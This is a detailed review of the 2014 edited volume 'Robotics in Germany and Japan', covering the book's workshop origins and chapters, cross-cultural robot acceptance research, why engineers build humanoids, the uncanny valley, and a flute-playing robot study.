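# "Robotics in Germany and Japan" (2014), edited by Michael Funk and Bernhard Irrgang

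## The book, its origins and its contents

*Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014), edited by Michael Funk and Bernhard Irrgang, is a collection of twelve chapters in English about what robots are, what people want from them, and whether a country's culture affects either. Philosophers wrote most of it. The academic publisher Peter Lang released it as volume 5 of Dresden Philosophy of Technology Studies, a series that Irrgang edits.

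### From workshop to open access

Most of the chapters originated in the workshop "Future of Robotics in Germany and Japan", held in Dresden on 11 and 12 November 2010. In the preface, the editors place it at TU Dresden, the city's technical university, where both worked. The programme, TU Dresden's *Future of Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2010), instead lists a room at Dresden's university of applied sciences. In their announcement, the organisers raised questions about trust in new technology and about how robots "influence, support and distract" daily life. They also introduced Japan as "a nation of technological inventions and wonders", a stereotype that some of the speakers later questioned.

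The Fritz Thyssen Stiftung, a German research foundation, paid for part of the event, and the University of Tokyo Center for Philosophy supported it through a programme of the Japanese education ministry and a national research grant. Kohji Ishihara, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, led the project under that grant, and all three chapters by authors working in Japan acknowledge the grant. The Japanese contributions therefore come from a small network around one project and are not a cross-section of Japanese opinion.

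Nine people lectured and Irrgang closed with a review. Five of the lectures became chapters under the same or a similar title. Funk had spoken about trust in robots between the generations but wrote about human knowledge. Jorge Solis, a roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo, had announced a talk on humanoid research and its social acceptability but wrote with Atsuo Takanishi about a flute-playing robot. Two lectures have no chapter, Arun Tripathi's on a "Eurasian" view of robotics and one on robotics research in Germany by Thomas Christaller of the Fraunhofer Society, a German organisation for applied research. Without Christaller's lecture, the book has no German counterpart to Ishihara's history of Japanese laboratories. Two authors, Michael Decker and Funk, partly fill this gap by drawing on a 2001 German expert report whose first author was Christaller.

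Peter Lang published the 184-page, peer-reviewed book in February 2014. It later became open access through Knowledge Unlatched, a scheme in which libraries jointly pay to make scholarly books free to read. The book's library record lists it in the scheme's 2018 round for older titles, and it was added to OAPEN, an online library of open-access books, in April 2019. The book's licence allows anyone to share it unaltered for non-commercial purposes.

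According to the publisher's page for Funk and Irrgang, Irrgang then held the chair at TU Dresden's Institute for the Philosophy of Technology, and Funk was a research assistant there. Irrgang had already written books on technology as power, on the human body and, in *Posthumanes Menschsein?* (2005), on artificial intelligence, robots and cyborgs. The first volume of the Dresden series, published in 2006, was Irrgang's comparison of how technology moves between Europe, India and China, so the intercultural frame is older than the workshop. Funk, born in 1985, belonged to a younger generation. He studied philosophy, German philology and history at TU Dresden and worked there from 2007 to 2015, according to the University of Vienna staff page *Michael Funk*. In February 2016 he took up a doctoral post in Vienna, at the chair of philosophy of media and technology.

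### The twelve chapters

The editors arranged the book in five parts. The table gives the page on which each chapter begins.

| Part | Author and page | Question or subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | Walther Ch. Zimmerli, 11 | What is a robot, and do cultural differences still matter once global firms share the same production systems? |
| Philosophical Frameworks | Bernhard Irrgang, 29 | Which kinds of human work can machines take over, and what sort of machine can cooperate with people? |
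| | Kohji Ishihara, 45 | What ethical questions arise when researchers build humanlike machines in order to understand humans? |
| | Mark Coeckelbergh, 59 | How should one think of the relation between robots and culture, if culture is not simply a cause of attitudes? |
| | Michael Funk, 69 | Does a robot with a human shape also have human knowledge? |
| Technology Assessment | Michael Decker, 91 | In which tasks can a robot replace a person, and by whose standards? |
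| Popular Culture and Music Robots | Maika Nakao, 113 | What do the robots of Japanese comics and animation reveal about Japanese identity? |
| | Jorge Solis and Atsuo Takanishi, 125 | How do musicians of different skill find playing with a robot flutist? |
| | Michael Funk and Jörg Jewanski, 135 | What have composers made of mechanical instruments, and what could musicians make of robots? |
| Essays | Gerd Grübler, 147 | Why do human-shaped machines both fascinate and worry Western cultures? |
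| | Kerstin Palatini, 163 | The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, responsibility and humanoid robots |
| | Manja Unger-Büttner, 171 | Can social stereotypes guarantee that people and robots interact properly? |

The chapters disagree in places, but the authors seldom argue with one another, so readers have to find the disagreements themselves. In the first nine chapters, cross-references are usually footnotes pointing to a neighbouring chapter, and when Funk discusses Coeckelbergh's ideas, he draws on articles published elsewhere.

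### What counts as a robot

Zimmerli, then president of the technical university in Cottbus, opens the book with a working definition of robots as "mechanical instruments displaying intelligent behavior" (page 12). The definition does not mention a human shape or an inner life. It covers a welding arm in a car factory but excludes a program that only prints sentences on a screen, because the program is not a mechanical instrument. Zimmerli does not specify how much intelligence the behaviour must display or how to test for it. On page 93, Decker quotes a somewhat fuller description of service robots as programmable tools that sense, think and act.

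Zimmerli reaches the definition through a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* (book 1, chapter 4), which Irrgang also quotes on page 32. Aristotle imagines tools that do their work on command, or even anticipate the command. He compares them to the legendary moving statues of the craftsman Daedalus and the three-legged stands of the smith-god Hephaestus that walked into the assembly of the gods by themselves. If in the same way "the shuttle would weave and the plectrum touch the lyre without a hand", master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves.

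Zimmerli reads this as a vision of the future from someone who had never seen an automatic machine, and links it to the classless society of Marx and Engels. That reading is generous, because Aristotle is explaining in this chapter why a household needs slaves, and the self-moving shuttle is his impossible exception. Zimmerli's more modest point, that people connected artificial helpers with labour long before they could build any, still holds. The word "robot" also has this connection to labour. It is Czech, not Russian as Zimmerli says, and comes from a term for forced labour. It spread to other languages through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* of 1920.

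Irrgang uses the passage differently. The English translation of Irrgang's chapter turns the statues of Daedalus into "constitutions", but it includes a part of the passage that Zimmerli leaves out, where Aristotle divides tools into those without a soul, such as a rudder, and those with one, such as the steersman's assistant. The assistant and the slave carry out instructions. Irrgang connects this to a distinction from the *Nicomachean Ethics* between *poiesis*, the routine making of things, and *praxis*, which Irrgang uses to mean planning, design and adjustment to the situation. (A third term, *theoria*, means reflection on the whole.) Machines can take over *poiesis*, and have taken over a good deal of it since the first automatic looms. Repair, maintenance and new construction require creative handling, which Irrgang reserves for people. Irrgang therefore remarks, on pages 32 and 33,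 that there is no fundamental difference between an automatic weaving machine and a humanoid robot, since both carry out a pattern of work that somebody else has laid down.

Zimmerli draws a similar line by a different argument. On pages 18 and 19 he asks whether machines can design other machines, judge which software suits a given aim, and set the aims themselves. He answers yes to the first two and no to the third, adding that the third answer "has to be" no, since otherwise people would have no privileged position left. This is candid, but it is a decision about how to use the words "human being" and gives no evidence about what machines can do, so it will not persuade a reader who doubts that people hold such a position.

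Zimmerli also extends the definition beyond the single machine. A robot arm on an assembly line may perform its programmed movement perfectly and still achieve nothing because no parts are arriving. Whether its behaviour is intelligent then depends on the whole line, including its supplies and the people who run it. Zimmerli calls such a system a "meta-robot", and it is his main subject from page 21 on.

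### Humanoids, androids and service robots around 2010

Zimmerli warns on page 15 that anyone who mistakes a robot for an artificial human will never understand what robots can do for society. Most of the other authors nevertheless write about machines with a human form. Decker distinguishes humanoid robots from androids on page 99. A humanoid robot has a head, a trunk, arms and often legs, but anyone can see at a glance that it is a machine. An android is a robot whose makers want people to take it for a human being, in looks and in behaviour. Decker notes that some writers call the female version a "gynoid". The book does not follow the distinction consistently, since Grübler uses "android" fairly freely for human-shaped robots and Ishihara counts the most lifelike androids among the humanoids.

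Three robots represented the state of the art. Honda introduced ASIMO, a walking humanoid, in 2000 (Nakao mistakenly gives 2005), after a research programme it had begun in 1986 and kept secret for ten years. ARMAR, from Karlsruhe, appears on the cover in a photograph by Funk. It is human-like only from the hips up and rides on a wheeled base; its builders wanted a robot that could share a kitchen with a person. In 2006, Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University presented Geminoid, an android copy of himself that he made partly to see how his students would react.

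The authors knew that none of these was in ordinary use. Irrgang begins his chapter with a German service robot that can open a door, but not one that sticks because its frame has warped.

On page 93, Decker cites the International Federation of Robotics' provisional definition of a service robot as one that works partly or fully on its own and does something useful for people or equipment outside manufacturing. Such a robot need not look human. By the end of 2008, manufacturers had sold about 63,000 service robots for commercial use worldwide. Defence, rescue and security accounted for 30 per cent of them, and agriculture, mainly milking machines, for 23 per cent. Robot nurses and robot companions, which take up much of the book's discussion, were still largely prospects.

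### The fields the authors come from

Roboethics, one of two practical fields behind the chapters, is ethics applied to the design and use of robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002. Ishihara (p. 45) dates its start as an academic field to about 2004, when Italy hosted the first international symposium on the subject and the robotics society of the IEEE, a large engineers' association, set up a committee. Its aim, like that of the ethics of brain research or nanotechnology, is to identify problems before the public encounters them, but this can mean debating machines that may never exist.

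Technology assessment has a similar aim but a different method. Specialists from several disciplines study the likely effects of a technology so that governments and other bodies can make informed decisions about it. Decker asks engineers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists in turn whether a robot can replace a person in a given task. Their answers may differ, because a robot may perform a task well and still be too expensive, or leave nobody clearly liable when it does damage.

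The other two fields come from philosophy, and Irrgang, Coeckelbergh and Funk all work in them. Hermeneutics is the theory of understanding and interpretation. It began with the reading of the Bible, and in the nineteenth century Friedrich Schleiermacher turned it into a general method for texts. Funk tells this history on pages 71 to 73 and argues that it left philosophers ill-equipped to talk to engineers, who work with things. Later writers, among them Irrgang and the American philosopher Don Ihde, extended interpretation to tools and to the trained body. On this wider view, a person who learns what an unfamiliar instrument can do by handling it is already interpreting, even without words.

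Phenomenology is the study of how things appear in lived experience. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, and his successor, Martin Heidegger, influence much of the book. On pages 64 and 65, Coeckelbergh argues that the same robot can appear as a machine to one person and as something close to a conversation partner to another, and that neither way of seeing it is the single correct one. He rejects the view, which an engineer may hold, that a robot is really motors and code and that whatever else people see in it is illusion. What a person sees in a robot depends partly on habits and skills learned from others.

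## Whether Germans and Japanese see robots differently

If people learn how to see robots from those around them, Germans and Japanese may see the same robot differently. Many writers of the time took such a difference for granted. Rathmann (2013), in *Cultural difference in Robotics*, described "vast differences" between Japan and the West, represented by Germany, above all in service robotics. The contributors to Funk and Irrgang's book disagree. Irrgang argues for two separate traditions, Coeckelbergh doubts that culture causes attitudes at all, and Zimmerli thinks globalisation has made the difference unimportant.

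### Two traditions

Irrgang (pp. 34–38) traces the European robot to the working machine. It replaces labour in societies that value labour highly, and in European stories it often acquires a "terrible independent existence". He points to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Čapek's *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel against their makers and enslave them. He says that the Japanese humanoid robot comes from folk culture and pre-scientific myth and has the features of a child, and that this is why the Japanese public accepts it more readily.

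The main link to folk culture is the *karakuri ningyō*, or mechanical doll. Irrgang finds the first mention of one in a collection of tales from 1110, and says that people saw the mechanism behind such figures as magical and cheerful. Ishihara (p. 48) begins the history later, with the clockmaker Takeda Ōmi, who opened a karakuri house in Osaka in 1662. The *Karakuri-zui*, a technical manual from 1796, includes an illustration of a wind-up doll that carries tea.

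Irrgang's own examples make the contrast less clear. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical flute player was entertaining audiences in 1738, and Irrgang calls the eighteenth century the century of androids. Europe therefore had playful automata too, until engineers lost interest in them during the Industrial Revolution. Ishihara suggests that Japanese makers kept to entertainment because the government banned novelties in 1721 to promote frugality but exempted show business. Craftsmen therefore went on refining karakuri for the stage, isolated from industry.

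In a footnote, Ishihara also cites Erich Pauer, who wrote a detailed history of karakuri and found no direct connection between them and modern robots. Ishihara's account of their revival suggests how people came to believe there was a connection. In 1967 Shōji Tachikawa and students at Waseda University rebuilt the tea-carrying doll from the old manual. Tachikawa's short introduction to karakuri then opened the first issue of the journal of the Society of Biomechanisms Japan, the group that led early Japanese robotics. The dolls may well have inspired the engineers, but the engineers had already started their own research when they began presenting the dolls as forerunners of robots.

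Irrgang adds a social reason. He writes that Japan's ageing society "completely" refuses guest workers and prefers robots. He gives no figures, and "completely" is too strong, because Japan has taken in foreign workers as technical interns since 1993 and in 2019 introduced a visa for skilled workers in fields that include nursing care. Coeckelbergh (p. 62), following the Japan scholar Cosima Wagner, writes that the image of a robot-loving nation made it easier for the public to accept robots, and not foreign workers, as the answer to a labour shortage. If so, the affection for robots was partly a product of the policy of choosing them over foreign workers.

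Irrgang reports that older people were slow to accept ifbot, a conversation robot, and that a robot that helps with dressing or washing makes people uncomfortable. Shigeki Sugano's trials of Twendy-One, a prototype household robot, brought Japanese robot dreams "right back to the ground" (p. 38).

### From "robot cabinet" to Astro Boy

The most famous Japanese robot is the fictional hero of Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952 and reached television in 1963. He is a robot child, and a scientist builds him in the image of his own dead son. According to Nakao (p. 113), Masato Hirose, who led the creation of ASIMO, said Honda had ordered him to make an Astro Boy.

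Nakao's chapter undermines the idea that Japanese affection for robots is ancient. The play *R.U.R.* reached Japan in 1923, and the robot came to symbolise anxiety about a mechanised civilisation. Calling someone a robot meant that somebody else controlled them. In 1931, during the country's first robot boom, the politician Ichirō Hatoyama mocked the government as a "robot cabinet" because it had lost its head, the prime minister.

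From the late nineteenth century, Japanese intellectuals worried about how to import Western science without losing a Japanese identity, and some appealed to tradition, looking for a native science to set beside the Western one. Nakao sees the Marxist thinker Kazuo Fukumoto's 1944 study of karakuri as part of this search.

In Japanese fiction, the robot became a friend after 1945, which Nakao (pp. 117–122) attributes to Japan's defeat. Adults bore responsibility for the war, so the new heroes were children, and robots gave them strength. In *Tetsujin 28-go* (1956), a boy controls a giant robot that his father built as a weapon for the Pacific War. In *Mazinger Z* (1972), a schoolboy climbs inside the machine, and in *Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995), the machine is alive and responds to the pilot's state of mind. Nakao interprets the children as Japan, which had become politically dependent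 on the United States, and the robots as the power it regained through technology.

This is an interpretation of a few famous series, and Nakao offers no evidence that viewers understood them this way. Two of the series ran abroad, as *Gigantor* and *Tranzor Z*, so audiences without that history could enjoy them too. The chronology is more persuasive than the symbolism. Shinto, Buddhism and karakuri were already old in 1931, so they cannot by themselves explain how the robot went from an insult to a hero within a generation. The stories are also less cheerful than their reputation suggests. Astro Boy grieves because he has no "mind", and Tezuka later denied that the comic expressed a positive view of science and technology.

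### Culture as a form of life

Coeckelbergh (pp. 60–61) collects the usual explanations of Japan's supposed love of robots. They include puppets, comics, gardens that imitate nature by artificial means, a social ethic of harmony, and Shinto, in which spirits can inhabit objects, even tools. One of his sources, Naho Kitano, credits the success of Japanese robotics to animism, the belief in such spirits, and to *rinri*, the Japanese understanding of ethics. Capurro (2011) also presents Kitano's argument in *The Quest for Roboethics*, a survey of the field.

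Coeckelbergh raises five doubts (p. 62). Surveys had not found the Japanese to be as positive as the stereotype suggests. Western films have friendly robots too, such as R2-D2 and Wall-E. Economics and politics also play a part. Japanese companies knew factory automation well and were looking for new markets, and post-war governments pressed for robots that would entertain people or help with an ageing population, rather than for military robots. Nobody has proved that culture causes people to adopt a technology, and he doubts that anyone could. Finally, the story may be a form of orientalism that credits a people seen as exotic with a "natural" bond to machines, and the Japanese have also applied it to themselves.

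The economic doubt is stronger than he suggests, because even the size of Japan's lead depended on how robots were defined. According to Pohl (2015), in *A Comparison of Websites by Robot Manufacturers in Germany and Japan*, the Japanese robot association classed 47,000 machines as robots in 1983, but only about 3,000 of them would have met German engineers' criteria.

Coeckelbergh still gives culture a role. He proposes that robots are "hermeneutic tools" (p. 63), things people use to work out what a human being is. In the West, people usually do this through a "negative anthropology", which defines humans by what they are not. Descartes treated animals and the human body as machines, so he could place what is distinctively human in the soul. Stories about the golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, compare human creation with God's. People once distinguished themselves from gods and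 now distinguish themselves from their own technology. Coeckelbergh thinks that people in both East and West use robots to understand themselves, but almost all his examples are Western.

He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "form of life" for culture, meaning the shared practices within which words and things make sense (p. 65). On this view, Shinto and Astro Boy are part of a background that makes some ways of talking about robots and acting towards them possible and rules out others, but they do not cause a Japanese person to like robots. Robots also change that background as people use them. He therefore asks designers to follow safety rules and also to imagine how a particular robot would fit into a way of life and change it.

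It is hard to say what evidence would count against this, because a gap between two countries in a survey can be explained by different forms of life, and the lack of a gap by overlapping ones. But if a certain background is a condition of possibility for seeing a robot as a companion, people who lack that background should not see it that way. Devoted Western owners of robot dogs would then show that Shinto is not required, or that forms of life do not follow national borders. Observers could also follow a household over months and record whether its members start to talk about a robot and treat it differently. The first of his five doubts is easier to refute, since it is an ordinary claim about what surveys find.

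### Toyota and Volkswagen

Zimmerli (pp. 22–24) takes a third position. The robots on a car assembly line are the same in Japan, Germany and the United States, but the meta-robot, the line as a whole with the people who run it, differed. Toyota was known for *kaizen*, or continuous improvement, while European car makers followed Taylorism, which splits work into fixed, closely measured steps. Each side has since tried the other's method, and Zimmerli says that Volkswagen is now in some respects "more Toyota than Toyota ever was". He concludes that globalisation is ending any decisive cultural difference in the use of robots.

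Zimmerli supports this with an example from only one industry, and he doesn't measure how much either company has changed. The example also favours his conclusion, because car makers compete in the same markets and their managers can order staff to adopt a foreign production method. Managers have no such control over how German or Japanese pensioners feel about a machine in the bathroom. Zimmerli grants that everyday cultures still differ, and Irrgang is writing about those cultures, so both could be right.

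Pohl's comparison of German and Japanese manufacturers' websites suggests the same. Pohl calls progress in robotics a global phenomenon but lists national contrasts. Japanese companies can hardly dismiss their core staff, at least in theory, so machines compete less with workers there. German manufacturers, in Pohl's account, put function before a human appearance. Funk also distinguishes a shared science of robots from local ways of handling them.

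### What surveys and experiments have found

The main survey behind Coeckelbergh's first doubt supports it less well than he suggests. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries, including 109 Germans and 135 Japanese, for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007). Respondents rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. The Japanese were less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots (1.75 against 2.10) and about the influence of robots on society (2.63 against 2.94), but more negative about emotions in dealings with robots (2.84 against 2.49). The second and third differences were only just statistically significant. Americans were the least negative on the first two counts, so the Japanese were not the keenest on robots, but compared with Germans they fit the stereotype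 on two of the three counts.

The sample weakens even that result. About half of the respondents came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose members were more positive about robots. They made up 60 per cent of the Japanese group but only 38 per cent of the German one, which may account for part of the gap. Judging by the published test statistics, membership explained more of the variation than nationality did on two of the three scales. This would fit Coeckelbergh's view, because a community of robot-dog owners is more plausibly a form of life than a whole nation is. However, Bartneck and colleagues could not tell whether the community made people like robots or whether people who already liked robots joined it.

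Coeckelbergh's other source, *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008), compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University, so it provides no evidence about Germans. It used a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words with two keys. Someone who links weapons more closely with robots than with humans will sort faster when robots and weapons share a key. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, though it may pick up common cultural associations that the person does not endorse.

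The Japanese academics had far more experience of robots than the American group, but the two groups' attitudes differed little. MacDorman and colleagues compared men and women separately because 95 per cent of the Japanese group were men, against 52 per cent of the American group. Both groups preferred people to robots, though the preference was about half a point weaker among Japanese men than among American men on a seven-point scale. In the sorting test, both groups associated pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, and to the same degree. Both also associated robots with weapons, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

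They concluded that something other than attitude explains why Japan adopted so many robots. In 2000 it had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States, a gap far too large to be explained by a half-point difference on a questionnaire. One likely reason is that Japanese companies retrained workers replaced by robots, while American companies more often dismissed them. Earlier interviews with Japanese researchers also cast doubt on the cultural explanations. Several said that comic-book robots had drawn them into the field, but some of their colleagues did not believe such stories. Many named Shinto animism as the reason Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it.

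Recent experiments have looked at behaviour as well as opinions. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people in Japan and the United States play two economic games in which each player chooses between self-interest and mutual benefit. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese treated both alike. According to *Philosophy*, a notice from LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, the reason may be that Westerners feel guilty after exploiting a person but not a machine, while the Japanese feel guilty in both cases.

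This is the best evidence for a real cultural difference, but an earlier experiment is evidence against one. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that participants from the same two countries cooperated less with machines than with humans. Giving the machine a virtual face of a suitable ethnicity reduced the bias in both countries. Neither experiment included Germans. Karpus nevertheless conjectured in the Munich notice that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. By then such taxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix, even though American players had exploited the machines in the experiment.

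The most direct recent comparison of Germans and Japanese contradicts the stereotype. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), Zeng, Fechner and colleagues showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and described an encounter with it in public. They then asked them whether they would accept such robots in their city and how they felt about this one. The table shows some of the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7 except in the last row.

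| Measure | Germans | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of the robot in one's city | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Joy | 4.44 | 4.00 |
| Expected enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 |
| Desire for human-like features (difference not significant) | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Experience with robots (1 to 6) | 2.34 | 1.93 |

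Both groups would accept the robot, the Germans slightly more readily, though this difference is only just significant (p = .045). The differences in fear and threat are larger and much less likely to be due to chance. They conflict with Irrgang's account, in which Europeans are the ones who fear the machine. The Japanese also showed no significantly stronger desire for human-like robots. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bernotat and Eyssel that likewise found lower acceptance among Japanese than German respondents, but for service robots in the home rather than robots in streets and stations.

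Zeng and colleagues also used an algorithm that infers causes from patterns in the answers. Acceptance depended directly on usefulness, interest and the absence of anger among Germans, and on trust, surprise and the absence of fear among the Japanese. Perceived social norms mattered equally in both countries. So two populations may accept a robot to almost the same degree for different reasons, a possibility that neither Irrgang nor Zimmerli considers. But the data come from one questionnaire about one picture, and such an algorithm can only suggest causes.

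Part of the gap may also come from how people use rating scales. On most questions, about pleasant and unpleasant feelings alike, the Japanese averages are closer to the middle of the scale and the Japanese answers vary less. If people in Japan avoid the ends of a scale more than people in Germany do, they will appear both less joyful and more fearful whatever they think of the robot. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the same people about something unrelated to robots, or observe how they react when the robot approaches.

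## Why engineers build humanoid robots and who answers for them

Zeng and colleagues asked Germans and Japanese how much they wanted a cleaning robot to look human, and both groups' average answers fell below the middle of the scale. Engineers in both countries have still been building human-shaped robots for decades, and two chapters of Funk and Irrgang's book examine why. Ishihara (pp. 45–58) draws on what leading Japanese roboticists wrote about their aims. Decker (pp. 91–110), a technology assessor in Karlsruhe, asks what a human shape is good for, whether a robot can take a person's place, and who is liable when it does damage.

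### Building in order to understand

Ishihara argues that Japanese work on humanoid robots followed a "synthetic approach" from the beginning, in which researchers try to understand human beings by building machines like them. To learn how people walk, for example, a researcher can film and measure walkers, or build a pair of legs and find out what keeps them from falling over. Masahiro Mori, one of the founders of Japanese robotics, wrote in 1968 that analysis was not enough and that people had to make humans to understand them. He thought this applied to an eye or a finger as much as to intelligence.

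British and American researchers started from other aims. Ralph Mosher of General Electric, who developed a four-legged walking machine in the 1960s, wanted machines to do the heavy labour while a person supplied the judgement. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a human being using only typed messages, so the body plays no part. Ishihara (pp. 50–51) points out that neither man tried to reproduce a whole person, since Mosher left out the intelligence and Turing the body. Ichirō Katō's laboratory at Waseda University did try, and by 1973 had built WABOT-1, which its makers called the world's first full-scale humanlike robot. Rodney Brooks and colleagues at MIT began work on their humanoid, Cog, only in 1993.

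The dates support Ishihara's account better than the engineers' motives do. Katō described biomechanisms, the field he and Mori helped to found, as engineering that draws on biology to benefit health care, everyday life and manufacturing. An engineer with that aim studies the body to make a better artificial hand, rather than making a hand to study the body. Ishihara partly concedes this, writing that the first generation wanted to understand biological mechanisms in order to reproduce their functions (p. 53) and that the term may be redundant if all engineering is synthetic (p. 54). The term fits Hiroshi Ishiguro, who began building androids around 2001, much better than it fits Katō.

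### Servants, buddies and androids

Ishihara (p. 54) distinguishes three things roboticists may want to build: servants under human control, "buddies" that communicate with people, and androids. His sources disagree about which to choose.

Susumu Tachi wants robots to be servants and sets three requirements for them (p. 46). A robot needs "safety intelligence": it must recognise where people are, predict what would happen if it carried out a command, and refuse a dangerous one. It must not be anonymous, so that everyone can tell who is operating it. And it should be a "shadow" (*bunshin*) of its user. Tachi advises against building the alternative, the robot as "Other", an autonomous being with will and emotion, partly because it would be unclear who was responsible for its actions. But a robot that refuses its user's command because of its own prediction is already somewhat independent,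 so safety intelligence fits awkwardly with the idea of a shadow.

Katō wanted to build a "personal robot" that could talk with people and work in services. He estimated that WABOT-1 was about as intelligent as a one-and-a-half-year-old child, but Ishihara does not mention any test that supports this. Mori had proposed a research project on artificial hands with Katō, but he rejected Katō's goal of a personal robot. In the 1968 paper, he distinguished robots as buddies, which he traced back to marionettes, from robots as slaves, and said that the buddies of comics and exhibitions "are not our goal".

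Ishiguro worked with Kokoro, a company known for its museum dinosaurs, on Geminoid and on similar robot copies of his daughter and a well-known broadcaster. He wants to know what humans are. He says that anyone who took one of his robots apart would find only machinery and programs, so people project any mind they see in it. But he thinks humans have no "evident" mind either. Ishihara calls this a kind of reductionism.

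Ishihara concludes that roboethics must include a debate about the society and human relations that people want robots to help create. In a footnote (p. 55), he predicts that social and ethical constraints will prevent anyone from building a robot with a mind indistinguishable from a human one, and adds that ethics thereby answers the philosophical question of whether robots can have minds. But preventing people from building such a robot would not settle whether one is possible.

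### The uncanny valley

Mori is best known for a short 1970 essay on the "uncanny valley", in which he argued that people feel more affinity for a robot the more it resembles a human, but only up to a point. When the likeness is close but imperfect, affinity drops sharply, and it recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. One of his examples is an electric artificial hand, which is uncanny because it looks very much like a living hand but is not one. He advised designers to stop at a moderate likeness, the peak before the valley, rather than risk the drop by pursuing a closer one. He also suggested that an "inhuman design", which deliberately avoids imitating people, might be just as pleasant.

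The large Japanese companies built robots that do not look human enough to fall into the uncanny valley. Honda's P2, unveiled in 1996, and its successor ASIMO move like people but have plainly mechanical heads. Ishiguro instead aims for robots humanlike enough to get past the valley. He appeals to the same essay by Mori, because he thinks the valley arises from the way people understand one another and therefore deserves study. Mori did propose mapping the valley, but he wanted the map to help designers create affinity without imitating humans.

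Mori illustrated his curve with examples but did not measure it. In one of the book's three closing essays, Grübler (pp. 147–161) calls it more a speculative thought experiment than an established fact, but uses it to explain why androids both attract and frighten people in Western cultures. He argues that an android embodies the unanswered question of whether human beings are machines. The answer matters greatly, in his view, because some technologists hope to preserve themselves for ever if humans are machines. An android in the valley is not clearly a thing or a person, and Grübler compares the horror this causes to the horror of a zombie.

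### What a human shape is good for

Decker (pp. 101–106) finds three reasons in the technical literature for building humanoids, and robot builders often give more than one. The practical one is that homes and workplaces suit human bodies. Doorways are about 80 centimetres wide and two metres high, steps match the length of a leg, and handles fit a hand, so a robot built like a person can use them without alterations. People also know how to behave around a human body. They keep about an arm's length away and adjust their grip when carrying something with another person. A robot with arms can also learn by imitation, because each movement of the human teacher corresponds to one of its own.

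A robot needs only humanlike limbs and joints to use stairs and handles, as Decker notes, so none of this requires an android. A closer likeness to humans might make the robot easier to interact with intuitively, but he suspects that a face showing feelings the machine does not have would irritate people.

Sales offer a rough check on the practical argument. Manufacturers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026), about four times Decker's total of 63,000 for all years up to the end of 2008. The federation now counts medical robots separately, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same machines. Transport and logistics robots made up 47 per cent of the 2025 sales, followed by hospitality robots and then cleaning robots, mainly for floors, according to the federation's press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots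 Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold that year. Most of their uses are still specialised, and many require a person to steer the robot remotely.

Robots have moved into spaces full of people, as Decker expected, but rarely in human form. A machine that carries boxes or cleans a level floor can run on wheels. Legs and hands make more sense for a robot that has to do many different jobs in the same building, which is the kind of robot the engineers Decker quotes had in mind.

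Decker's second reason is the old dream of creating artificial people. He traces it from the eighteenth-century philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who said that man is a machine, to Vaucanson's flute player and the chess-playing "Turk", which had a person hidden inside. The dream may explain why engineers love the work, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay for it. Decker cites one paper that opens with the dream and then deals only with technical questions.

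The remaining reason, that humanoids teach us about ourselves, is the same idea as Ishihara's synthetic approach. Decker's best example is the desert ant, which finds its direction from the polarisation of sunlight using three sensors. Rolf Pfeifer's team in Switzerland gave a robot the same arrangement of sensors. The robot was less accurate than a real ant when it simply read the pattern, and matched the ant only when it subtracted the difference between two of the signals from the third. Pfeifer therefore proposed that an ant's neurons can do this kind of calculation. Biologists would still have to check, because a machine can equal an animal's performance by a different method.

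Engineers who build robots in order to understand something need to give them a human shape only when they are studying the human body or people's reactions to it. Androids are useful for studying such reactions. Grübler reports Ishiguro's finding that people could not look an android in the eye while lying to it, even though they knew it was a robot (p. 147). Grübler asks whether anyone should want machines that exploit reactions people cannot control.

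### Making music with a humanoid

Solis and Takanishi (pp. 125–134) studied what happens when people play music with a humanoid. Their flute-playing robot from Waseda, the WF-4RIV, has 41 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and artificial lungs, lips, tongue, vocal cord and fingers. They built it to learn about human motor control, make robots easier to interact with and provide new kinds of entertainment.

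Musicians who play together watch one another for signals, and the better player adjusts to the weaker one. Solis and Takanishi therefore gave the robot cameras and microphones and designed two ways of playing with it. For beginners, a virtual slider sets the tempo of a fixed sequence of notes. When the air in the robot's lungs runs low, the system fades out the slider's effect, which shows the player the robot's physical limits. Advanced players first teach the robot which note or melody goes with each angle of their own instrument, and it then plays the one that matches. In the trial, the musician linked A4, B4 and C5 to angles of 110, 93 and 60 degrees.

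Two beginners, two intermediate players and two professionals then rated the system from 1 (insufficient) to 10 (excellent) on three questions. Experienced players gave lower marks for responsiveness than beginners. Less experienced players thought the beginners' mode suited their skill better, while more experienced players preferred the advanced mode. Marks for musical usefulness and creative inspiration were middling at every level. Solis and Takanishi report these patterns but do not print the scores.

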